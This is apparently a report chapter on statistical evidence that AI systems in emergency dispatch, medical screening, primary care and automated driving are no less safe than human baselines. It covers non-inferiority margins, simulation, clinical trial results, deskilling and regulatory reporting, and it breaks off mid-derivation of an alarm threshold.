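Instead of showing that an AI is no less safe, a developer may settle for the weaker claim that tests did not show it to be worse. Suppose an ambulance service lets AI assess 500 calls about life-threatening emergencies while staff assess another 500. The AI misses 35 (7%) and the staff miss 25 (5%). The difference is not statistically significant, so the developer announces that the test did not show the AI to be worse.

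But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one percentage point in the AI's favour to five points against it. The AI could be missing almost twice as many emergencies as the staff, and the trial was too small to tell. A trial of ten calls would nearly always lead to the same announcement, however bad the software, so a rule that accepts this kind of claim rewards developers for collecting less evidence.

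A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the AI instead. It uses the margin m from the no-less-safe rule to compare two hypotheses about the shares of life-threatening calls that the AI and the staff miss:

H₀: p(AI) − p(staff) ≥ m

H₁: p(AI) − p(staff) < m

The testers assume that the AI is worse by at least the margin m (H₀) until the data rule this out. The AI passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below m. With a margin of one point, the AI in the small trial fails because it could be five points worse.

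### How many calls the test needs

If the AI and the staff are really equally good, the number of life-threatening calls needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(AI)(1 − p(AI)) + p(staff)(1 − p(staff))] / m²

The two z values again limit the chances of the two possible mistakes. With z₁ at 1.96, the usual choice, an AI that is worse than the staff by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. With z₂ at 0.842, an AI that is as good as the staff has a 20% chance of failing.

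Suppose both miss 5% of life-threatening calls and the margin is one percentage point:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.01² ≈ 7,460

Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number, to about 29,800 in each arm.

Only life-threatening calls count towards these totals. If one in 50 of the control room's 100,000 calls a year is life-threatening, the room handles 2,000 such calls annually. A trial in that room alone would take about seven and a half years with a one-point margin and about 30 years with a half-point margin, too long to be useful in either case. Ten similar rooms working together could finish the one-point trial in nine months.

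An AI that is better than the staff needs fewer calls to show that it is no less safe. If it misses only 4%, about 1,690 calls per arm are enough with a one-point margin. Kalra and Paddock suggested a non-inferiority test for cars in this situation, where people would accept slightly worse performance but expect better.

If the margin m is zero, no trial can be large enough to prove that an equally good AI is no worse, because the required number of calls grows without limit as m approaches zero. An AI that misses 4% could still pass, with about 6,740 calls per arm. So a regulator who demands statistical proof that an AI is no less safe, with zero margin, is in effect requiring it to be safer.

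### What a pass means

A system can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse than the staff it is compared with. Suppose a trial has 100,000 life-threatening calls per arm, and the AI misses 5.4% of them while the staff miss 5.0%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The AI passes with a one-point margin because the whole interval is below one, but the interval is also entirely above zero, which shows that the AI misses more calls than the staff.

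The test also covers only the harm that the testers measured. This one leaves out false alarms, so an AI that flagged every call would miss nothing and pass.

Showing that a system is no less safe than its baseline also does not show that it is acceptably safe. For example, an AI that misses 5% of emergencies may match the current staff, but that is a poor standard if a well-run service misses only 2%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often compare AI with people or older software that nobody ever formally certified. It argues that such "no worse than baseline" reasoning weakens a safety case, because the argument then relies on statistical inference instead of deduction from a specification.

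### Who should set the margin

A statistician can calculate how many calls each margin requires, but choosing the margin means deciding how many extra missed emergencies are acceptable, which is not a technical question. In the control room, a margin of one point allows up to 20 more missed emergencies a year, and half a point allows up to 10.

The developer should not choose the margin, because doubling it cuts the required trial size to a quarter. The ambulance service has a similar conflict of interest if the AI would save it money. The public authority responsible for patient safety is probably best placed to choose, after consulting doctors and patients. It should publish the margin before the trial begins, since anyone who has seen the results can pick a margin that the AI meets.

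The authority should also explain what callers get in return for the margin. A small margin may be reasonable if callers now wait three minutes and the AI answers at once, because the shorter wait could save more lives than the margin puts at risk. If the only benefit is a smaller wage bill, callers bear the risk while the savings go to someone else.

A margin in percentage points can become too generous when the staff's miss rate is lower than expected. One point is a fifth of a 5% miss rate but half of a 2% rate. The authority could avoid this by setting the margin as a proportion of the staff's miss rate, though the trial would then have to be larger if that rate turned out to be very low.

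Another safeguard is to also require that the AI's measured miss rate be no higher than the staff's. The AI in the huge trial would fail this test, but so would about half of all systems that are exactly as good as the staff. An authority that fears a gradual decline may find that acceptable.

### How small losses add up

Repeated approvals could cause such a decline, as in the chain of medical devices. If a service that missed 5% of emergencies replaced its system five times, and each new system missed one percentage point more than the last, the service would end up missing 10%.

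A decline that steep is unlikely if every trial is properly run, since an AI that is one point worse passes only 2.5% of the time. Smaller losses are much more likely to pass. With 7,460 calls per arm, an AI that is half a point worse has about a 28% chance of passing. If developers submit four such systems, there is a 73% chance that at least one passes. Five successive replacements, each half a point worse, would raise the miss rate from 5% to 7.5%.

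The remedy is to compare every new version with the original staff as well as with its predecessor, and to keep the total loss in safety within one margin. But once the AI has taken over, no staff are left to compare it with. The service could keep the recorded calls from the first trial, along with what happened to each patient, and run every later version on them. The recordings would go out of date, and developers would have to be kept from training on them, but the service could use them to detect a steady decline that a series of separate trials could miss.

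### Simulating what happens on the road

Evidence from trials and mileage comes too late to help an authority decide whether to approve a new vehicle. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore describe three ways to estimate the vehicle's residual risk in advance. All three cover situations in which every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example because developers did not foresee the situation or because the sensors detect less in fog. Engineers already have established methods for hardware faults but little experience of estimating the risk from hackers. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining the numerical estimates with qualitative arguments.

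The first method is to simulate many driving scenarios and weight each by how often it occurs:

risk = Σ (frequency of scenario × chance of a crash in it × severity of the crash)

*When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, by Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, takes the frequencies from a database of real driving kept by their employer, the Dutch research organisation TNO. The database contains 6,316 cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, from more than 110,000 km of driving on European highways, or about 57 per thousand kilometres. The researchers describe each cut-in by a few numbers, such as the speeds of the vehicles and the gap between them, and work out how common each combination is. A computer can then generate realistic variations, simulate the automated vehicle's response, and estimate how badly people would be hurt in any crash.

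Simulation is faster than road testing. At 80 km/h, the EU's indicative figure allows one death per 800 million kilometres, a distance over which a vehicle would meet about 46 million cut-ins. By the 3/n rule, about 140 million simulated cut-ins without a death would show that deaths from cut-ins alone do not exceed this limit. A large computer cluster can simulate that many, which is far more than any test driver could encounter.

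The result depends on accurate frequencies, a complete enough list of scenarios, and simulated sensors that fail as real ones do. Even the frequencies can be uncertain. In the TNO data, the most common gap in a cut-in was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany. But the German figure came from only 161 cut-ins, so Op den Camp and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions from the difference.

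A missing scenario is more dangerous. By the 3/n rule, a situation that never appeared in 110,000 km might still occur once every 37,000 km. At that rate, the vehicle would exceed one death per 800 million km if more than about one in 22,000 encounters were fatal, and no simulation can test this if nobody has thought of the situation.

According to Op den Camp and colleagues, a situation that is routine for one system can be critical for another with a different design. For example, a badly trained program may brake hard at a shadow on the road that a human driver would hardly notice. The researchers therefore call it a common misconception that developers can save time by simulating only dangerous scenarios.

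TNO's researchers can calculate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete database and from too few simulations, and a regulator should ask for that uncertainty range as well as the best estimate. The range is reliable only if the sensor models are realistic. If the simulated camera works better in rain than the real one, running more simulations will not correct the error.

### Replaying recorded drives

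The second method uses complete recordings of real journeys by automated vehicles. The developer runs a new version of the software through them and counts the crashes it would have had. Because the recordings contain ordinary traffic in its natural proportions, nobody needs to estimate how often each scenario occurs. The method also partly solves the problem of changing software, since the developer can test each new version on the same recordings.

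Replay can reveal situations missing from the first method's list. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest searching the recordings for events in which the vehicle nearly broke a safety requirement. Developers can then add these events to the scenario database and simulate thousands of variations of each.

The main weakness of replaying recorded drives is that the people in a recording cannot react. If the new software brakes two seconds earlier than the old version, the driver behind would have responded, but the recorded car keeps coming and may drive through the simulated one. A developer has to replace the recorded driver with a model of one, which brings back the modelling assumptions that replay was supposed to avoid. The recording becomes less useful the longer the simulated journey differs from it.

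There must also be enough recordings from places like those where the vehicle will operate. Replaying ten million miles without a fatal crash gives an upper bound of three deaths per ten million miles, the same as driving them would. That is more than 25 times the American fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Replay is therefore more useful for showing that a new version is at least as safe as the last on familiar roads than for showing that either is safe enough.

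### Multiplying separate failure rates

The third method uses only real-world tests, but it splits a rare failure into several more common ones that developers can measure separately. Suppose a vehicle meets one obstacle an hour, and someone dies only if its camera and its radar both miss the obstacle. To stay below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the two sensors must not fail together more than once in ten million encounters. If their failures are independent, it is enough for each to miss fewer than about one in 3,200, because

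(1/3,200) × (1/3,200) ≈ 10⁻⁷

By the 3/n rule, about 9,500 encounters with no misses are enough to demonstrate this for each sensor. Testing the pair directly would take 30 million.

The method needs fewer encounters only because it assumes that the sensors fail independently. Without that assumption, 9,500 successful encounters show only that the sensors fail together less than about once in 3,200 encounters, a limit 3,000 times too high. Ciuffo and colleagues accept the method if the system's architecture establishes "a certain degree of statistical independence", but they do not say how much is enough.

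Butler and Finelli explain why tests cannot prove that two programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But a shared weakness could make them fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Testers could run both programs for a century, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they were independent. Measuring the joint failure rate directly would take as much testing as using two programs was meant to save.

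There is evidence that the assumption of independent failures is often false for software. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, which the researchers ran on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli think it is reasonable to assume independence for hardware faults if the parts have separate power supplies, casings and shielding, but not for design mistakes.

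A camera and a radar fall in between, because heavy rain can make both fail, as in the shuttle example. The method is therefore most useful when the developer can also measure how often the sensors fail together in bad weather.

### Combining earlier evidence with operation

Before a vehicle goes on the road, its developer usually has evidence from simulations, tests and design records. The 3/n bound doesn't include this evidence, so it is the same for a carefully developed system as for a hastily built one with the same operating record. Bayesian methods use the earlier evidence to set a starting probability that the system is safe enough, then update it as the system operates.

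That starting probability is hard to choose honestly, and a convenient choice can produce almost any answer. Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and their co-authors have worked on an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors make only one or two statements that they feel able to defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with those statements.

Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Before operation, independent assessors are 90% confident that a system's true rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸. The least favourable case consistent with this is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ and a 10% chance that it is just above 10⁻⁷, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After n hours without a death, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

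0.9e^(−n/10⁸) / [0.9e^(−n/10⁸) + 0.1e^(−n/10⁷)]

The Bayesian probability that the system is good enough reaches 95% after about 8.3 million hours, a little over a quarter of the 30 million that the 3/n rule requires. It is also easier to interpret, because it applies to this particular system, if one accepts the assessors' starting point. The 3/n rule limits how often a method would wrongly pass a bad system.

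The number of hours needed depends heavily on how confident the assessors are at the start. If they are 50% confident, the system needs about 33 million hours, slightly more than with the 3/n rule. If they are 10% confident, it needs 57 million. If they are 95% confident, it needs none, because they have already assumed the conclusion. A good development process doesn't translate into a percentage for this initial confidence.

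A developer should therefore not choose the starting probability for its own product. A regulator could ask several independent assessors for their starting probabilities and require the system to pass even with the most sceptical one. The regulator should also find out how much a single death would change the result. In the example, if 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ are the only two rates considered and the system kills someone just as it reaches 8.3 million hours, the probability that it meets the limit drops from 95% to about 66%.

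## Services in which AI advises a person

If software assesses emergency calls by itself, an ambulance service can compare the software's mistakes with those of the staff. More often, the software only advises a call-taker. Its accuracy alone then can't show whether callers are as safe as before, because their safety also depends on which advice staff follow, what they stop checking, how they use their time, and how they cope when the software is down.

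Suppose staff in the control room miss 100 of the 2,000 life-threatening calls they take each year. An AI working alone would miss 80, of which staff miss 20 and catch 60. It would flag the other 80 calls that staff miss, and if they act on half of those alerts, they catch 40 more emergencies. But if staff also start to assume that a call without an alert is not life-threatening, and now miss 45 of the 60 they used to catch, they miss 105 emergencies a year. The service is then worse than before, by five missed emergencies a year, even though the AI alone would miss fewer than the staff alone.

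People can also fail to benefit from an excellent model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. In other experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI literacy. Sánchez warns that this evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies.

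### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The trial closest to the control room example took place at Copenhagen's emergency medical service between September 2018 and December 2019. A machine-learning model analysed calls and estimated, second by second, the likelihood that the patient's heart had stopped. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which randomised 5,242 calls that the model had flagged as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for half of these calls, and the computer suppressed the alert for the other half.

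After the researchers removed false alarms and some other calls, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, with or without the alert. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without.

The model's score alone would have been misleading. Across 1,110 cardiac arrests, the model detected 85.0% and dispatchers detected 77.5%, but dispatchers who saw its alerts still failed to recognise 22 arrests that it had flagged. They had some reason to be sceptical, since only 17.8% of the model's alerts were real arrests, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. The tool also gave no reasons for its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial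 Intelligence?* Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

The recognition rate alone would also be misleading, because it doesn't count false alarms. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each extra arrest. Some of those ambulances might have kept other patients waiting. The trial could not have detected such harm, because after randomising the calls, the researchers excluded those without a confirmed arrest.

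The trial also covers only arrests that the model flagged. The model missed about 167 others, and the trial can't show whether the lack of an alert made dispatchers less likely to suspect an arrest. Because the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, any general change in their habits, for better or worse, would have affected both groups.

The servers were too small, and the resulting downtime left a quarter of all calls unprocessed. The 54 extra arrests would have raised recognition by 4.9 percentage points among the calls the model processed. If arrests were equally common in the unprocessed calls, the increase among all calls would have been only about 3.6 points.

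A simple 95% confidence interval for the trial's main result runs from 1.6 points worse with the alerts to 6.8 points better. The alerts probably helped a little, but they would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point.

Later writers still rely on the model's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, credits a group of technologies, including AI for dispatchers, with improving survival. It cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls to show AI's potential for recognising arrests. Such an analysis can show which calls the model would have flagged, but the trial had already found that flagging an arrest may not change what the dispatcher does.

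### Mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. In the AI group of Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

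The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20. The AI passed, but it would have failed with a 15% margin. A 20% margin allows about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened, and the trial's result is compatible with anything from 62 fewer to 32 more.

Whether 35 is too many depends on how much the AI benefits women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with the AI and 5.0 without it, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These substantial benefits make the margin easier to defend than if the AI had only saved money.

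The detection rate alone would have been misleading. An early analysis of 80,033 women in the trial found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. But the detection rate can rise because screening finds slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, even while a single tired reader misses an aggressive one. Counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, helps check what screening missed. It doesn't identify unnecessary diagnoses, and Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither those nor deaths from breast cancer.

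Interval cancers take years to appear, so the trial's result came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last women joined in December 2022. The trial used version 1.7 of its software, and developers had released newer versions by then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of a commercial model with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. These data therefore give a buyer no reason to expect the upgrade to prevent more missed cancers.

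The saving in work creates a further risk if a clinic cuts its staff to match. If the software then fails and the clinic goes back to two readers, the remaining radiologists will have about 79% more readings to do than they are used to. The trial can't show how such a clinic would cope, because its programme still had enough radiologists to read half of the women's mammograms twice.

### A consultation aid in Kenyan clinics

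Penda Health runs a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice. Penda's AI Consult tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal but may overrule it.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had it. By their ratings, the clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

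Patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

Error ratings alone would have made the evidence look stronger than it was. The physicians judged written records, and the AI prompted clinicians to write longer ones. A well-documented visit can look like better care even if the patient receives the same treatment. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% rather than 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because an AI had influenced the notes. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

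One way to avoid this problem is to have a doctor examine the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted care plans and could revise them after feedback from an AI. Physicians on site saw the same patients and assessed both versions of each plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions, whose results do not depend on how well anyone writes.

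Patients' responses can be a misleading measure of the quality of their care. In the Penda study, patients who had received medicines that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients were presumably content because they got the antibiotic they wanted.

The tool also did little until Penda changed how clinicians used it. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. The share fell to 20% in the AI group after Penda coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The benefit that Korom and colleagues measured therefore came from the software and the management campaign together, and another clinic that bought only the software might not get it.

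Clinicians with the AI also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. At that pace, a clinician who sees patients back to back for eight hours would see 29 instead of 37. An error rate per visit doesn't count the other eight patients, who would have to wait or go home.

### The later randomised trial at Penda

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better in a second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in 2026. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. They recorded a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

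There were 102 failures (2.2%) with the AI and 94 (2.0%) without it, which on its own would suggest slight harm. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This suggests a benefit, but the trial was too small to confirm it. The direction probably changed because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585.

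Once again the notes improved more clearly than the outcomes. Reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. Of 1,000 red alerts they examined, they judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. This time the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool need not slow clinicians down much.

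Agweyu and colleagues call the AI "safe" in their abstract, which goes further than the data allow. In the discussion, they warn that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety, since they had set no non-inferiority margin. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the AI and 17 without it. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI could have nearly doubled the odds of death or admission. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

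The trial is more informative about treatment failures, where the estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer to one more per 1,000 patients. If a health authority had set a margin of two more failures per 1,000 in advance, the tool would probably have passed.

### Doctors who get used to AI and then work without it

A trial that compares staff with and without AI can miss a change in how well they work unaided. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected adenomas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and used it in only some examinations.

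One study's analysis included only the 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI tool was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A hospital that measured only AI-assisted examinations would not have noticed the fall in its doctors' unaided detection rate. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection rates by an average of 8.1 points. If it added as much to the Polish doctors' new unaided rate of 22.4%, they would find adenomas in 30.5% of patients when using it. That would look like a large gain over their colleagues' unaided work that week, but it is only about two points above the doctors' original rate. If the tool were off for more than about a quarter of examinations, the centres would find fewer adenomas overall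 than before they bought it. In Copenhagen, the model missed a quarter of calls because of downtime alone.

The Polish study doesn't prove that doctors lost skill, because it compared two periods without randomising patients. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more prone to adenomas. The fall in the detection rate remained after adjustment for age and sex. It may also exaggerate the danger to patients, because the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change and doctors found eight cancers in the second period, compared with six in the first.

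A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before the AI period, 39.5% during it and 36.3% afterwards. The rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last period. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

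This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23% after the AI was removed, nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI completely, while the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it, which may make it easier to get into the habit of waiting for the computer.

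van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that losing some unaided skill is not always harmful. Doctors may use the attention they save to inspect more of the bowel or to judge what they find. It becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills that staff need when the AI fails or misleads them. The letter recommends measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori add that loss of skill in the control groups of randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI.

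### What health and emergency-call guidance leaves open

Some guidance for emergency calls already sets numerical targets. The American Heart Association's goals for emergency telephone staff, which predate most AI call tools, are to recognise 75% of all cardiac arrests outside hospital and 95% of those that a call-taker could have recognised. Staff should recognise an arrest within a median of 90 seconds and get someone to start chest compressions within 150. These goals measure the response to cardiac arrest well, but they set no limit on false alarms and do not cover other patients waiting for an ambulance, so a service could meet them all and still harm more people overall.

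England's general standard for organisations that deploy health software, DCB0160, requires a hazard log, a safety case and a named clinical safety officer. It covers every kind of hazard, but each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The EU's AI Act will require people who oversee high-risk systems, including those that classify emergency calls, to be able to guard against relying on them too much. It sets no limit on how often staff may follow wrong advice and no minimum for how well they must work without the system.

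European specialists in endoscopy have published a curriculum for using AI safely, though critics say such training guidelines rest on little evidence. In Kenya, the medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The research ethics committees and the trial's safety board were still responsible for protecting patients in the study, but it was not their job to decide how safe the tool must be in everyday use.

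### A written requirement for the control room

An authority could fill these gaps with a requirement like the following. The numbers are illustrative and assume 20 control rooms like the one in the example, each with 100,000 calls, 2,000 life-threatening emergencies and 60 serious harms a year.

| Part | Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Every emergency call to the 20 rooms for 12 months, including calls that the AI did not process or flag | Leaving out downtime, false alarms or the emergencies that the AI missed |
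| Harm measure | Deaths and serious injuries within 30 days that a better or faster response would probably have prevented, per 100,000 calls; doctors judge them from hospital and death records without knowing which rooms had the AI | Counting only the harm that the AI reduces, or mistaking better notes for better care |
| Baseline period | The 12 months before any of the rooms uses the AI | Choosing an unusually bad season, or testing against staff who have already lost skill |
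| Comparison design | A random draw gives the AI to ten rooms; the other ten carry on without it, and the analysis adjusts for each room's baseline | Crediting the AI with the effect of new ambulances or a mild winter |
| Margin | At most 10% more serious harm than without the AI, or six more per 100,000 calls | Deciding after the results how much harm is acceptable |
| Confidence | The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two harm rates must be below 1.10 | Passing because the trial was too small to detect harm |
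| Caller groups | In each group named in advance, the share of life-threatening emergencies missed may be at most two percentage points higher than in the rooms without AI | A lower total that hides more danger for some callers |
| Fallback | Each call-taker works one shift in ten without the AI, and on those shifts may miss no more than one percentage point more emergencies than staff in the other rooms; each room keeps enough staff to run without the AI | Loss of skill, and staff cuts that make an outage dangerous |
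| Decision | The public authority responsible for patient safety sets and publishes these terms before the trial, and decides on the result | Letting the supplier or the ambulance service judge a product from which it gains |

Rooms, rather than individual calls, are randomly assigned to use AI or not because callers to the same room share ambulances. If calls were assigned individually, as in Copenhagen, a false alarm in the AI group could delay an ambulance for someone in the other group, and the harm would be counted against the staff working without AI.

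Randomising rooms makes the trial less precise, because calls to the same room are similar. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this kind of similarity by enlarging their sample by half. With the same allowance here, an AI that reduces serious harm by 10% has about a 79% chance of passing. An AI that is exactly as safe as the present service has about a 27% chance, and would need more than four years of data to reach an 80% chance. Rooms may differ by more than this allowance covers. The authority could check this with data from the baseline year before it sets the length of the trial.

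The margin is stricter than it looks because, in a trial of this size, the upper end of the interval falls below 1.10 only if measured harm is about 5% lower with the AI.

The caller groups could include children, people who speak the language poorly, people who are not with the patient, and people in an outlying district with a single ambulance. A group that makes 5% of the calls would have about 1,000 life-threatening emergencies on each side of the trial. An equally safe AI would exceed the two-point limit by chance in about one trial in 50. But a real increase of two points would go undetected about half the time, so the authority should also play recorded calls from each group to the AI and check which emergencies it flags. If the AI breaches a group's limit, it should stop handling that group's calls until the supplier has found the cause, even if the total has improved.

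Shifts without the AI would count towards the AI rooms' total, because the service would keep running them after approval. If the AI is good, these shifts leave one caller in ten without its help, but they show the service every month how its staff would manage in an outage. They should not replace the original baseline, because if staff slowly lose skill, the AI will look better and better by comparison, even if callers are no safer than before it arrived.

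## Monitoring, updates and when to stop

The control room's trial would show how safe its AI was during one year, with one version of the software and one group of call-takers. After that, the supplier updates the software, experienced staff leave, and a new illness changes what callers describe. To keep enforcing the no-less-safe rule, a regulator needs new evidence and a plan in case the system becomes more dangerous.

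### What companies must report, and how fast

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports from companies that make or run automated vehicles. The current order requiring these reports, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and lasts until April 2028.

A company has five days from learning of a crash to report it if anyone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. The same deadline applies to crashes of self-driving vehicles if any vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles go into monthly reports if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the self-driving vehicle struck something or crashed alone. The order also covers crashes that a self-driving vehicle helped to cause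 without being in the collision, for example by braking so suddenly that two cars behind it collide. The deadline applies even if the company knows of the crash only from an unverified news report. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be penalized up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

These reports arrive quickly, but they cannot by themselves show whether a fleet is no less safe than human drivers. The order does not require companies to report how far each fleet drives, so NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the description of the crash and whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions. Without the version, outsiders cannot tell whether crashes became more common after an update. The order covers only crashes, and although NHTSA may investigate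 other dangerous incidents, it has to learn about them in some other way.

UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, has a broader reporting duty. Manufacturers would have to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary from a site that tracks vehicle rules, says the UN's guidance defines thresholds for critical occurrences and has separate templates for short-term and periodic reports. The working party submitted a finished version of the guidance in November 2026, but the European Commission had already proposed changes to the monitoring rules in October, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

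Under the UN system, one country can approve a vehicle that then crashes in another, so authorities also need to share reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal for the UN's older rule on automated lane keeping. It would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle, which would then have 14 days to put the report in a secure shared database.

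Section 38 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the transport secretary to monitor the general performance of the whole fleet of authorised vehicles, assess whether it is consistent with the safety principles, and publish a report every year. The minister can also vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, but section 38 does not specify what finding should lead to this. According to the Department for Transport, several respondents to the government's call for evidence wanted a clearly defined process for changing authorisations after a bad assessment or an incident investigation. Some also warned that companies might deliberately leave out minor incidents unless reporting was compulsory.

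### An alarm with a known error rate

One way to define such a process is to fix in advance the number of events that will trigger an investigation. Suppose a fleet that is exactly as safe as its baseline would have 10 serious events a year on average. If the events are independent, the chance of exactly k events in a year is

P(k) = e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

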